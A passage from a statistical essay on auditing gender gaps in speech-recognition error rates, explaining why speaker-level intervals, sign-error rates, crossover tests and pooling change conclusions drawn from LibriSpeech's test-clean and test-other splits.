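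These figures also show that the original significance claims were unreliable. If the speaker-level standard errors are right, an utterance-level interval for a recogniser with no gender gap would still exclude 1, wrongly indicating a significant gap, about 37% of the time on test-clean and 60% of the time on test-other.

Ignoring counting noise, the speaker spread is the standard error divided by √(1/20 + 1/20) for test-clean, which gives 0.43, and by √(1/16 + 1/17) for test-other, which gives 0.47. Both figures are slightly too high because they include counting noise. If a typical test-clean speaker has about 50 errors, the true spread there would be nearer 0.41. A spread of 0.45 means that in a group with a typical WER of 5%, about two-thirds of people have a WER between 3.2% and 7.8%. For comparison, if we place Wormald and Harrington's middle nine speakers at the centre of their range,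 the spread is roughly 0.55, or 0.40 without the man with 400 errors.

With a spread of 0.41, having each of the 40 speakers in test-clean read for ten more hours would reduce the standard error only from 0.136 to about 0.13.

More speakers don't guarantee a narrower interval if they also vary more. Liu and colleagues ran the same analysis on 17,783 voice commands from 95 speakers, more than twice as many speakers as in test-clean. The utterance-level interval for the gap ratio was 0.99 to 1.20, just short of significance. The speaker-level interval was 0.78 to 1.72, wider than either LibriSpeech interval. By the same arithmetic as before, the speaker spread was close to 1, about double that of LibriSpeech. Commands are short and full of contacts' names and song titles, which may make some people's recordings much harder than others', though Liu and colleagues don't look into the cause.

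A different method gives similar results on LibriSpeech. Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, computed intervals for a recogniser's overall WER, first by resampling utterances and then by resampling whole speakers. Resampling speakers widened the interval 2.0-fold on test-clean (from 3.54–4.00% to 3.33–4.23%) and 4.4-fold on test-other (from 9.66–10.53% to 8.40–12.20%), compared with 2.2-fold and 3.7-fold in the regression. Both analyses use the same 73 speakers, so the agreement supports the method more than the result.

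Liu and Peng also compared two recognisers with each other, and there the interval widened much less. Resampling speakers made the interval for the difference in WER only 1.2 times as wide on test-clean and 2.2 times as wide on test-other. A person who is hard for one recogniser is usually hard for the other, so much of the speaker's effect cancels. A gender comparison has no matched pairs, so nothing cancels. This may be why researchers still resample utterances. Most speech researchers do so to show that a new system beats an old one, and the method distorts that comparison less.

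Liu's 2026 paper reports the gap on both splits for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes speech as input. The gap ratio was 0.72 on test-clean and 1.16 on test-other, the same reversal as in 2021. Both gaps were significant without speaker terms, and adding those terms removed much of the apparent bias. In each split, this much newer system does worse for the same group as the 2021 system did, as one would expect if the particular speakers are responsible, though the texts they read could produce the same pattern.

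### Simpler ways to count speakers

An auditor can get this right without a mixed-effects model by having the bootstrap resample speakers instead of sentences. For each resample of test-clean, the program draws 20 men with replacement and takes all their sentences, including repeats when a man is drawn more than once. It does the same for the women. The result is a speaker-level interval. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends resampling by speaker, and *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes it as standard practice.

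With the speaker averages that Herron and colleagues recommend, an even simpler option is to run an ordinary test, such as a t-test, on one WER per speaker. The sample size for test-clean is then clearly 40 speakers, not 2,620 utterances.

Averaging over some unit other than the speaker solves only part of the problem. Garnerin and colleagues tested the gender gap on test-clean with books as the unit, 49 read by women and 38 by men. Books are a much better unit than sentences, but two books read by one person still share a voice. In the worst case, where all of a speaker's books have the same WER, the 87 books amount to only 40 observations, and the standard errors should be about 1.5 times as large. For the recogniser trained with 30% women's books, this correction would raise the gap's p-value from 0.003 to roughly 0.04, above the team's threshold of 0.01. The gap for the recogniser trained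 only on men (p below one in a million) would still easily meet that threshold. Garnerin and colleagues concluded that gender variation seemed negligible beside individual variation.

Economists usually handle this problem with clustered standard errors. The analyst fits an ordinary regression without speaker terms, then sums the prediction errors within each speaker and squares those sums to estimate the variance. Errors in the same direction add up and increase the standard error, while errors in random directions cancel. The method doesn't assume how speakers are distributed, but its justification depends on having many of them. Liu and Peng's 2019 proof for a closely related variance formula likewise requires the number of blocks to grow without limit.

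Different ways of averaging errors can give different results, because some weight speakers by how much they said and others weight them equally. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compares ways of adapting recognisers to people with a motor speech disorder. One of its comparisons was significant when errors were pooled but not when each of the six speakers counted equally. One option worked better for five speakers. The other worked better for the sixth by 1.12 points, but that speaker had contributed so little text that they had almost no effect on the pooled result. Auditors should therefore choose how to average before they look at the results.

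### Can more resampling make a gap significant?

Attanasio and colleagues' test of gender gaps in 19 languages is a harder case because the procedure looks careful. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 40% of the recordings, with equal numbers from the two groups, and computed each group's error rate. They identified individual speakers so that a few prolific ones would not dominate. Then they ran a t-test on the two sets of 1,000 error rates.

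The trouble is the last step, because the t-test treats each resample as a new observation. Its standard error shrinks with the square root of their number, so with $B$ resamples,

$$t \approx \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{SE of the gap}} \times \sqrt{B}$$

Suppose the measured gap is 0.2 points and its standard error is 1.4 points, as in the earlier example with 16 speakers in each group. The correct p-value is about 0.89. A t-test on 100 resamples gives about 0.16, and a t-test on 1,000 resamples gives less than 0.00001. The recordings and speakers haven't changed, so a researcher can make the p-value as small as they want just by resampling more.

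The paper's appendix on data splits checks whether the sampled subset is representative, but that check doesn't justify the t-test. Each round draws on the same speakers, and the Fleurs corpus has between 4 and 18 men per language, so the variation between rounds reveals little about how other speakers would have scored.

Some of the gaps that Attanasio and colleagues mark as significant may well be real, especially large ones in languages with hundreds of speakers. The test is easy to repair, because the spread of the gap across speaker resamples already estimates its standard error and needs no further division. With that change, going from 1,000 resamples to 10,000 makes the interval steadier without narrowing it.

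### Objections to counting speakers

One objection to speaker-level methods is that they need many speakers and the benchmarks have few. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of oral-history tapes, resampling the eight interviewees gave an interval of −0.1 to +1.0 points for one recogniser, narrower than the −1.1 to +1.0 from resampling the sides of the tapes. The paper warns against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence, because with eight people the ends of the interval depend heavily on who they happen to be.

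With very few speakers, an exact test is safer. The study of dysarthric speech compared two options on the same speakers, so it could flip the signs of the speakers' differences in every combination and count how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. Six speakers give 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With five speakers it is 0.06, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The equivalent test for a gender gap shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the speakers. Four women and four men, as in German Fleurs, allow 70 arrangements, while the 33 speakers of test-other allow more than a billion.

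LibriSpeech's sample of speakers is small but still usable. Maximum likelihood somewhat underestimates the speaker spread in small samples, and 1.96 is slightly too low a multiplier for the 40 speakers in test-clean or the 33 in test-other. Correcting for both would widen the speaker-level intervals by about 6% on test-clean and 7% on test-other. Both intervals already include 1, so widening them would not change the conclusion that neither gap is significant.

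Speaker effects also may not follow a normal distribution. The log scale helps because it allows a long tail of badly served speakers, but even on that scale the worst-served man in Wormald and Harrington's study is nearly four standard deviations above the others. Liu and colleagues suggest extracting the fitted speaker effects to check the assumption, and a plot of 40 points takes a minute to inspect. If one speaker stands out, the auditor can report the gap with and without that person. The speaker bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution, and it roughly agrees with the model on LibriSpeech, which suggests that the assumption isn't what makes the intervals wide.

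Recognition errors are also overdispersed. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but recognition errors come in bursts, so real counts vary more than that. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words into 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, and that 43% of these came from loops in which it repeated a phrase. One such loop can add more errors than the rest of a speaker's sentences together. Liu and colleagues note that dependent samples are a common cause of overdispersion. The speaker term deals with dependent samples, but not with bursts inside a single sentence.

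The remaining damage is probably small for a gender gap. Bursts make speakers' totals differ more, and the model includes that extra variation in the speaker spread, which correctly widens the interval. The problem is more serious for a feature that varies from sentence to sentence within one person's speech, such as a dropped "is", because the speaker term then does little to account for bursts.

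Liu and Peng (2022) raise the opposite concern, that treating each speaker as one block may be too cautious. They propose splitting a speaker's sentences into smaller blocks by meaning and treating unrelated sentences as independent. This turned the 40 speakers of test-clean into 822 blocks and gave intervals between the two extremes. But the blocks depend only on the text, and two sentences about different subjects still share a voice and a microphone. A gender audit is largely about voices, so the more cautious approach is justified there.

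Utterance-level intervals are still meaningful. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) says of its own results that, with few test speakers, such intervals mainly describe uncertainty over the sampled utterances. They show how much the WER might change if the same people read other sentences. That would suit a company tuning a dictation system for 40 known employees, but not an audit that draws conclusions about women and men.

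### What later benchmarks do

Five years after Liu and colleagues' paper, practice is mixed. The clearest adopters come from linguistics, where mixed-effects models were already common. Mojarad and Tang included a random speaker term in every regression in their study of African American English, and added other random terms only if they improved the fit. *Neyshekar* (2026), which introduces a corpus of read Persian, reports both the usual intervals and intervals from resampling its 30 test contributors, and notes that the latter are wider.

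In *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025) describe a public leaderboard that fits a mixed-effects Poisson regression to the Fair-Speech corpus, with a random term $u_i$. They never say that this term stands for the speaker, and if it doesn't, the regression has the same weakness as the utterance-level bootstrap. The leaderboard may avoid most of the problem by accident, because it uses only a tenth of the corpus. That is 2,648 recordings, or four or five per person if all 593 speakers remain. With a within-speaker correlation of 0.06, as on test-clean, the design effect would be about 1.2, compared with 3.6 for the full corpus.

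The leaderboard's use of p-values is harder to defend. When the gap for an attribute is significant, Rai and colleagues multiply that attribute's fairness score by the p-value divided by 0.05, so a p-value of 0.01 removes four-fifths of the score. But p-values fall as the amount of data rises, even if the gap stays the same, so testing the same recogniser on a larger sample would tend to make it look less fair.

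Other recent benchmarks don't account for speakers in their analysis. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 utterances and gave each group's WER a bootstrap interval from 200 resamples. In describing their method, they count group sizes in utterances and don't mention resampling by speaker. They call the gap between Black and white speakers significant for eight of the nine models because the intervals don't overlap. That gap is large and has the same direction in all nine, so it may well remain significant in a speaker-level analysis, but smaller gaps might not. Herron and colleagues list other studies that run their tests at the utterance level, including one that argues for doing so because it is simpler.

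## How often chance makes two splits disagree, and how to test a disagreement

Once the analysis allows for differences between speakers, neither LibriSpeech gap is significant, but the two estimates still point in opposite directions. An auditor needs to know how often samples of 40 and 33 speakers would produce estimates in opposite directions if the recogniser's true gap were the same on both kinds of recording.

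How often chance makes two splits disagree depends on the size of the true gap and on the standard errors. The intervals that Liu and colleagues published imply speaker-level standard errors for the log gap ratio of 0.136 on test-clean and 0.163 on test-other. At the utterance level, the standard errors are 0.062 on test-clean and 0.044 on test-other. The LibriSpeech probabilities and tests below were calculated from those intervals and do not appear in the paper.

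### Sign errors

A sign error is an estimate that has the opposite sign to the true gap. Suppose a recogniser has a slightly higher WER for men than for women among audiobook readers in general, but a higher WER for women among the readers who happen to be in test-clean. The estimate from test-clean is then a sign error, even if the scoring program counted every mistake correctly.

If estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value, the chance of a sign error is

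$$P(\text{sign error}) = \Phi(-d/s)$$

where $d$ is the size of the true log ratio, $s$ is the standard error and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For a true gap ratio of 1.1, $d$ is log 1.1, or 0.095. On test-other that is only 0.59 standard errors, so the split has a 28% chance of showing women served worse when men are.

The idea comes from Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, but they define it more narrowly. Their Type S error rate is the chance that an estimate has the wrong sign given that it is statistically significant:

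$$\text{Type S rate} = \frac{\Phi(-1.96 - d/s)}{\Phi(-1.96 - d/s) + 1 - \Phi(1.96 - d/s)}$$

The ratio is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction divided by the chance of any significant result. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but other research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under one percentage point. If the true difference were 0.3 percentage points, about 40% of the significant results from a survey of this size would be in the wrong direction.

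On LibriSpeech, sign errors among significant results would be less common with speaker-level intervals than with utterance-level intervals. For a true ratio of 1.1, test-other would produce a significant result only 9% of the time with speaker-level intervals, and about 6% of those results would have the wrong sign, showing the wrong group as worse served. With utterance-level intervals, which treat sentences as independent, it would produce a significant result 66% of the time, and 20% of those results would have the wrong sign.

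Significant estimates also overstate the gap between groups when the test set is small. On test-other, a speaker-level result can be significant only if the measured ratio is above 1.38 or below 0.73. If the true ratio is 1.1, every significant estimate exaggerates the size of the log ratio at least threefold.

Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, think these error rates have limited uses. They argue that Type S errors are a response to the problem of testing against a gap of exactly zero, and that testing against a minimum gap would be more coherent. For example, an auditor could test whether the ratio exceeds 1.1. On test-other, the measured ratio was 1.28, below the 1.44 needed to show this at the 5% level.

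Their objection is convincing for tiny gaps, since getting the direction of a 1.01 ratio wrong harms almost nobody. It is less convincing at 1.1 or 1.2, because a developer may well act on a gap of that size, and splits as small as LibriSpeech's often show it in the wrong direction.

### The chance that two splits disagree

Two splits disagree when exactly one of them has a sign error. LibriSpeech's test splits contain different speakers, so their errors are independent and the probabilities multiply. If the true log ratio $d$ is the same in both splits, and their standard errors are $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

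$$P(\text{disagree}) = \Phi(d/s_1)\,\Phi(-d/s_2) + \Phi(-d/s_1)\,\Phi(d/s_2)$$

The first product is the chance that the first split is right and the second wrong, and the other product is the reverse. With the speaker-level standard errors, this gives:

| True gap ratio in both splits | Sign error on test-clean | Sign error on test-other | Splits disagree | Both name the wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
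| 1.0 | – | – | 50% | – |
| 1.1 | 24% | 28% | 39% | 7% |
| 1.2 | 9% | 13% | 20% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

The same figures apply when women are served worse, so the row for 1.2 also covers a ratio of 0.83. With a ratio of 1.0, there is no wrong direction, and the splits disagree half the time.

So reversals between splits of this size are common unless the gap is large. Agreement is weak evidence too. With a true ratio of 1.1, the splits would agree 61% of the time, and in about one in nine of those cases both would show the wrong group as worse served.

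A reversal gives some information about the size of the gap. Opposite signs are about 65 times as likely if there is no gap as if the ratio is 1.5 in both splits. An auditor who sees opposite signs can therefore be fairly sure that the recogniser does not have a large gap in the same direction on both splits. It could still have a moderate gap in the same direction, or gaps that really differ between the splits.

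Larger splits disagree much less often. If speakers within each group have a spread of 0.45, roughly the figure for LibriSpeech, two splits with 100 women and 100 men each would disagree 13% of the time at a true ratio of 1.1, and 0.4% of the time at 1.2. Adding more small splits makes disagreement more likely, because each one is another chance for a sign error. At a true ratio of 1.2, four splits the size of test-other would show some disagreement 43% of the time.

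Two *significant* results in opposite directions should be far rarer than a simple reversal. If there is no gap and the intervals are correct, each split has a 5% chance of a significant result, and when both are significant, they will have opposite signs half the time. The probability of this happening is 0.05 × 0.05 / 2, or about 0.1%. An auditor who trusted the utterance-level intervals would take the LibriSpeech result as near-proof that the gap differs between the two kinds of recording.

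But those intervals are too narrow. With no true gap, they would still give a significant result 37% of the time on test-clean and 60% on test-other. The chance of significant results in opposite directions is then 0.37 × 0.60 / 2, or about 11%. That is roughly 90 times the nominal rate, and common enough that a single such disagreement needs no special explanation.

In another 11% of cases, both splits would show a significant gap in the same direction. This is arguably worse than a contradiction, because an auditor would probably accept it as a replicated finding. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem on LibriSpeech because the two splits contradicted each other.

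### How many speakers an audit needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers $n$ that each group needs:

$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between speakers within a group. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the significance level, and $z_\beta$ depends on the power, which is the probability of getting a significant result when the gap is real. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many speakers.

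Their example is a gap of 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 15 points, for which they report that about 35 speakers per group are needed. They describe the test as one-sided, but 35 is the number for a two-sided test, in which $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. A one-sided test at the 5% level has a $z_\alpha$ of 1.645 and needs only about 28. The larger number is right for a gender audit, because a one-sided test can detect a gap in only one direction, which the auditor has to choose beforehand, and the direction is in dispute on LibriSpeech.

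A 10-point gap is also far too large for LibriSpeech, where good recognisers have WERs below 10%. The formula works equally well with log ratios, using the log of the gap ratio for $\delta$ and the speaker spread for $\sigma$. With a spread of 0.45, a two-sided test and 80% power, it gives:

| True gap ratio | Speakers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 19 |
| 1.2 | about 96 |
| 1.1 | about 350 |

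Test-clean has 20 women and 20 men, just enough to detect a 50% difference in WER. Detecting a 10% difference would require about 700 speakers in total, nearly ten times as many as the two test splits have together.

The same calculation in reverse gives the smallest detectable gap, the smallest true gap that a test set would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. Gelman and Carlin note that 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the smallest detectable gap ratio is $e^{2.8s}$, or about 1.46 on test-clean and 1.58 on test-other. When women are served worse, the equivalent ratios are 0.68 and 0.63.

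Longer recordings cannot make up for missing speakers, because they reduce only the counting noise. If an average speaker's recording contains $e$ errors, counting noise adds roughly $1/e$ to $\sigma^2$ in the formula. A strong recogniser makes about 18 errors in eight minutes of reading. For a true ratio of 1.2 and a spread of 0.45, the number of speakers needed then depends on recording length as follows:

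| Reading per speaker | Errors per speaker | Speakers per group | Total speech per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4.5 | about 200 | 7 hours |
| 8 minutes | 18 | about 122 | 16 hours |
| 32 minutes | 72 | about 102 | 54 hours |
| Unlimited | – | about 96 | – |

Going from eight minutes to 32 adds 38 hours of speech per group and saves only 20 speakers. Short recordings of many people are more efficient if the main cost is recording and transcribing speech. If recruitment is the main cost, somewhat longer recordings may be worth it, but no amount of reading gets the number below 96. (Real errors come in bursts, so counting noise is probably larger than these figures assume, especially for very short recordings.)

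The weak point of any such calculation is the assumed gap. Herron and colleagues' formula uses the estimated difference between the groups as this gap, and they also use the formula to decide which small subgroups of the Fair-Speech corpus have enough speakers to report. The subgroups with the most extreme WERs therefore need the fewest speakers to qualify, and small subgroups are the most likely to have extreme WERs by chance. Herron and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the risk of wrong conclusions.

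Gelman and Carlin describe the same problem as a vicious circle. In a small study, only a large estimate can be significant, and a researcher who puts that estimate into a power calculation will conclude that the study was big enough. They recommend taking the assumed effect from outside the data and trying a range of values. For a gender audit, this could mean using gaps measured in larger corpora or giving the required number of speakers for several ratios.

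Testing on more speakers measures each trained recogniser more precisely, but it does not remove the variation between training runs. Ginjala and colleagues found that expanding their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances made the utterance-level interval for their fairness ratio nine times narrower. The standard deviation of that ratio between training runs barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

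They calculate how many training runs are needed with the same formula, using runs in place of speakers. To detect a difference of 0.5 between two systems' gender ratios with 80% power, a team would need to train each system three times. For accents on Common Voice it would need 94 runs, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". They treat all these numbers as rough because they estimated the variation between runs from only six. That variation doesn't affect the LibriSpeech disagreement, because Liu and colleagues tested the same trained model on both splits. It would matter to someone asking whether every model trained that way has the same gap.

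### Significant in one split but not the other

Auditors will more often find a milder disagreement, in which the gap is significant in one split but not in the other. As Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern explained in 2006, the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may itself be far from significant, so this pattern isn't enough to conclude that the recogniser is unfair on one kind of speech and fair on the other.

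The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how large the discrepancy can be. If two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, most researchers would call the first a null result and the second strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either estimate, and they differ by only 1.1 times that. Two runs of the same experiment would often differ by that much.

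This pattern is also common when nothing differs between the two settings. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, an article on clinical trials, shows that if two tests each have power $P$ and the true effect is the same in both, exactly one will be significant with probability $2P(1-P)$. This probability is highest, at 50%, when the power is 50%. On LibriSpeech, with speaker-level intervals and a true ratio of 1.5 in both splits, exactly one split would show a significant gap 36% of the time.

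Researchers often make this mistake. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could have tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently. Only 29% compared the two effects directly. In the rest, the most common approach was to note a p-value below 0.05 for one sex and not for the other.

More data does not always fix the problem. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) considers using this pattern as a formal test that an effect is present in one population and absent in another. The test works only if every real effect is large enough to be detected with near certainty. If one population has a substantial effect and the other a small one, then at some sample sizes the first is almost always significant and the second almost never is, so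 the test wrongly declares the small effect absent nearly every time.

Two gaps can differ significantly even when neither is significant on its own. If one estimate is 1.5 standard errors below zero and another, equally precise, is 1.5 above it, neither is significant. But their difference is 3/√2, or 2.1, times its own standard error, so the difference is significant. Estimates can also differ significantly when their 95% intervals overlap. If two equally precise intervals just touch, the difference between the estimates is already 2.8 times its standard error. The overlap between LibriSpeech's speaker-level intervals therefore doesn't settle whether the gaps differ.

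### Testing whether the gap differs

A proper test compares the two gaps directly. For independent estimates $R_1$ and $R_2$ of a ratio, the usual statistic is

$$z = \frac{\log R_2 - \log R_1}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

At the speaker level, LibriSpeech's gap ratio is 0.88 on test-clean and 1.28 on test-other. The logs of these ratios differ by 0.375, with a standard error of 0.212, so $z$ is about 1.8 (p = 0.08). The test-other ratio is 1.45 times the test-clean ratio, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.20. At the utterance level, the ratios are 0.86 and 1.34 and the standard error of the log difference is 0.076, so $z$ is about 5.8 ($p < 10^{-8}$).

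Liu and colleagues published their results to two decimal places, which limits the precision of these calculations. *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* covers this problem for medical risk ratios, which use the same formula. Rounding has little effect here. Whatever the unrounded figures were, the speaker-level $z$ must lie between about 1.7 and 1.85, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

A p-value of 0.08 probably overstates the evidence for a real disagreement, because researchers tend to test two splits only after noticing that their signs are opposite. With no true gap and two equally precise splits, the difference test gives a false positive 5% of the time overall, but nearly 10% of the time among pairs with opposite signs. An auditor who tests only after seeing a reversal would get a $z$ of about 1.8 or more by chance about 15% of the time.

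However, the test has little power. If the true ratios were 0.88 and 1.28, two splits of this size would produce a significant difference only about 42% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with identical gaps and with very different ones.

### Testing for a crossover

A gap can differ in size between two kinds of recording without changing direction. If men's WER is 10% higher than women's on clean speech and 50% higher on difficult speech, men are served worse on both. In a crossover, the population gap has opposite signs under the two conditions. This matters more in practice, because a developer would have to help women on one kind of speech and men on the other.

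Medical statisticians face the same problem when a drug might help one group of patients and harm another. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that the two true effects do not have opposite signs. Hudson and Shojaie explain that the test statistic is the distance, in standard errors, between the estimates and the nearest pair of values that satisfies this hypothesis.

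On LibriSpeech, test-clean's estimate is 0.94 standard errors below zero and test-other's is 1.52 above it. The shortest way to make the signs compatible is to move the test-clean gap up to zero. The statistic is therefore the square of the smaller distance, 0.94² or 0.89. For two groups, the p-value is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the statistic:

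$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\chi^2_1 > 0.89) \approx 0.17$$

This is the same as a one-sided test on the weaker of the two results. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, explain why one side is enough. The null hypothesis is hardest to rule out when one true gap is zero and the other is very large. The large gap's sign is then practically certain, so a false alarm requires the other estimate to fall far from zero in the opposite direction. At the 5% level, the test finds a disagreement between independent splits when the two estimates have opposite signs and both are more than 1.64 standard errors from zero.

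(The same threshold works if the estimates are positively correlated, as they might be if the same people recorded both splits. The difference test would then need a different standard error, because the shared speakers' effects would partly cancel.)

The results of the two tests are:

| Question | Speaker-level standard errors | Utterance-level standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gap differ between splits? | z ≈ 1.8, p ≈ 0.08 | z ≈ 5.8, p < 0.00000001 |
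| Does the gap change direction? | p ≈ 0.17 | p ≈ 0.008 |

At the utterance level, even the more demanding crossover test gives a clearly significant result, but that result is unreliable because the test uses standard errors that are too small. If there were no gap in either split, the crossover test would wrongly find a crossover about 15% of the time with utterance-level standard errors, compared with 0.5% with correct ones.

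That 0.5% is well below the nominal 5%, and Miller and colleagues point out that such a cautious test has low power when both gaps are close to zero. They show that any test that avoids this must reject the null hypothesis for some estimates arbitrarily close to satisfying it, so they do not recommend using one. For LibriSpeech, if the true ratios were exactly 0.88 and 1.28, the recommended test would detect the crossover only about 11% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 210 speakers of each gender for clean speech and 56 of each for difficult speech. A p-value of 0.17 from 73 speakers is therefore hardly evidence against a crossover.

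An auditor can run these tests with only the estimates and their standard errors, without the original recordings. Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, provides a short program for this in the statistical language R. The program also handles more than two groups, which would be useful for a corpus with several test splits.

### Combining the splits

If the two splits measure the same gap, their average is a better estimate than either alone. The usual method weights each log ratio by the inverse of its squared standard error:

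$$\log R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\log R_1 / s_1^2 + \log R_2 / s_2^2}{1/s_1^2 + 1/s_2^2}$$

Pooling the two splits, with 59% of the weight on test-clean and 41% on test-other, gives a gap ratio of about 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.26. If both splits share one gap, men's WER could be anywhere from 16% lower than women's to 26% higher. Pooling reduces the smallest detectable ratio from 1.46 and 1.58 for the separate splits to about 1.34, which is still too large for most audits.

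Pooling doesn't fix bad standard errors. With the utterance-level figures, test-other gets two-thirds of the weight, because the harder split has more errors and its interval looks narrower. The pooled ratio becomes 1.16, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24. An auditor would report a significant gap against men, even though the two splits contradict each other.

The calculation also assumes that the true ratio is the same in both splits, and an average can be misleading if it isn't. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give an example from language model testing. On 2,365 multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen2-1.5B won by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. The average, a 6.4-point lead for Qwen2-1.5B, hides this reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and a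 pooled comparison gave a single winner in 15 of them.

Li and Ni's rule is to average over a condition only if published results do not name it and its levels are interchangeable. Researchers nearly always say whether a LibriSpeech result comes from test-clean or test-other, so an auditor following this rule should analyse the splits separately. Li and Ni argue that wrongly separating two settings only reduces statistical power, whereas wrongly pooling them can hide a real reversal.

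That argument is less decisive for LibriSpeech, because its splits lack statistical power. Li and Ni's reversals are also better established than the LibriSpeech disagreement, since their intervals exclude zero in both directions even after correction for testing many pairs of models. The best reason to pool the LibriSpeech splits is that chance could easily have produced their disagreement. Whether averaging them makes sense depends on how Panayotov and his colleagues divided the recordings.

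### Allowing the gap to vary between splits

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling the splits and keeping them apart. It treats each split's true log ratio $\theta_k$ as a draw from a normal distribution, and the measured log ratio $y_k$ as a noisy version of it:

$$\theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_k, s_k^2)$$

The average log ratio over splits of this kind is $\mu$, and $\tau$ is how much the true values vary around it. If $\tau$ is 0, every split has the same gap and the model gives the pooled estimate. If $\tau$ is very large, one split provides almost no information about another, and each keeps its own estimate. In between, the model pulls each estimate towards the average, which is called shrinkage, and it pulls the less precise estimate harder.

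For the speaker-level LibriSpeech results, the estimates depend on $\tau$ as follows:

| Assumed τ | Average gap ratio (95% interval) | Test-clean | Test-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pooling) | 1.03 (0.84 to 1.26) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 (0.81 to 1.33) | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 (0.74 to 1.48) | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Very large (no pooling) | – | 0.88 | 1.28 |

A $\tau$ of 0.1 means that a split's true ratio typically differs from the average by about 10%. At this value, the reversal nearly disappears on test-clean, where the estimate of 0.98 is close to no gap. With a $\tau$ of 0.2, the reversal remains, but both estimated gaps are smaller than the measured ones. The average is uncertain in every case, and its interval widens as $\tau$ grows because two splits are a small sample of all possible splits.

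Choosing $\tau$ is difficult. A common formula from meta-analysis, the field that combines results from separate studies, gives about 0.22 here, but that estimate rests on a single difference between two numbers, which a $\tau$ of zero could also have produced. An auditor with only two splits has to use outside information, such as how much the gap varies between other corpora, or show the results for several values of $\tau$. With ten or more splits, each with its own speakers, the auditor could get a usable estimate from the data.

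Drug researchers use the same models when a trial includes several regions or types of patient. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that the simplest version, with one grouping variable and no other adjustments, can be fitted to summary data. Published gap ratios and speaker-level intervals would therefore be enough to fit it.

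Related methods borrow information between groups of people instead of between splits. *Model-based metrics* (2021) reports intervals for small groups that are narrower and often more accurate than those calculated for each group separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. These methods could help with a subgroup such as older women with a particular accent, for which a corpus may have only a handful of speakers, but each observation would have to be a speaker rather than a sentence. The extra precision comes from assuming that groups resemble each other in ways the model can describe, so it is least reliable for a group unlike the rest.

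## Reversals that come from how the test data were put together

The calculations so far treat each split's speakers as a random sample of some population, but LibriSpeech's makers sorted speakers by how badly an older recogniser transcribed them. That criterion is very close to what a fairness audit measures. Selection like this could reverse a gap even with thousands of speakers, as could a difference between the women and the men in accent, health or choice of book.

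### How LibriSpeech was divided

According to Hugging Face's dataset card, Panayotov and his colleagues trained an acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that interprets sound, on recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal. Using it with word-pair statistics from each book's text, they transcribed the whole collection and compared the output with the books. They ranked the speakers by WER and split the list roughly in the middle, labelling the lower-WER speakers "clean" and the rest "other".

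Because the recogniser used statistics from the book, unusual vocabulary probably affected the ranking less than voice, accent and microphone did. A recording counts as "clean" if the older recogniser transcribed it well, even if a fridge hums in the background.

According to Söhler and colleagues, the team drew the test-clean speakers at random from the clean half, but took the test-other speakers from the third quartile by WER to make that set more challenging. The third quartile could mean the third quarter of all speakers, just above the middle of the ranking, or the third quarter of the "other" half.

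*Contrastive Predictive Coding Based Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019), a study of recognising people by voice, lists the number of women and men in each part of the corpus. Adding up the training, development and test speakers gives:

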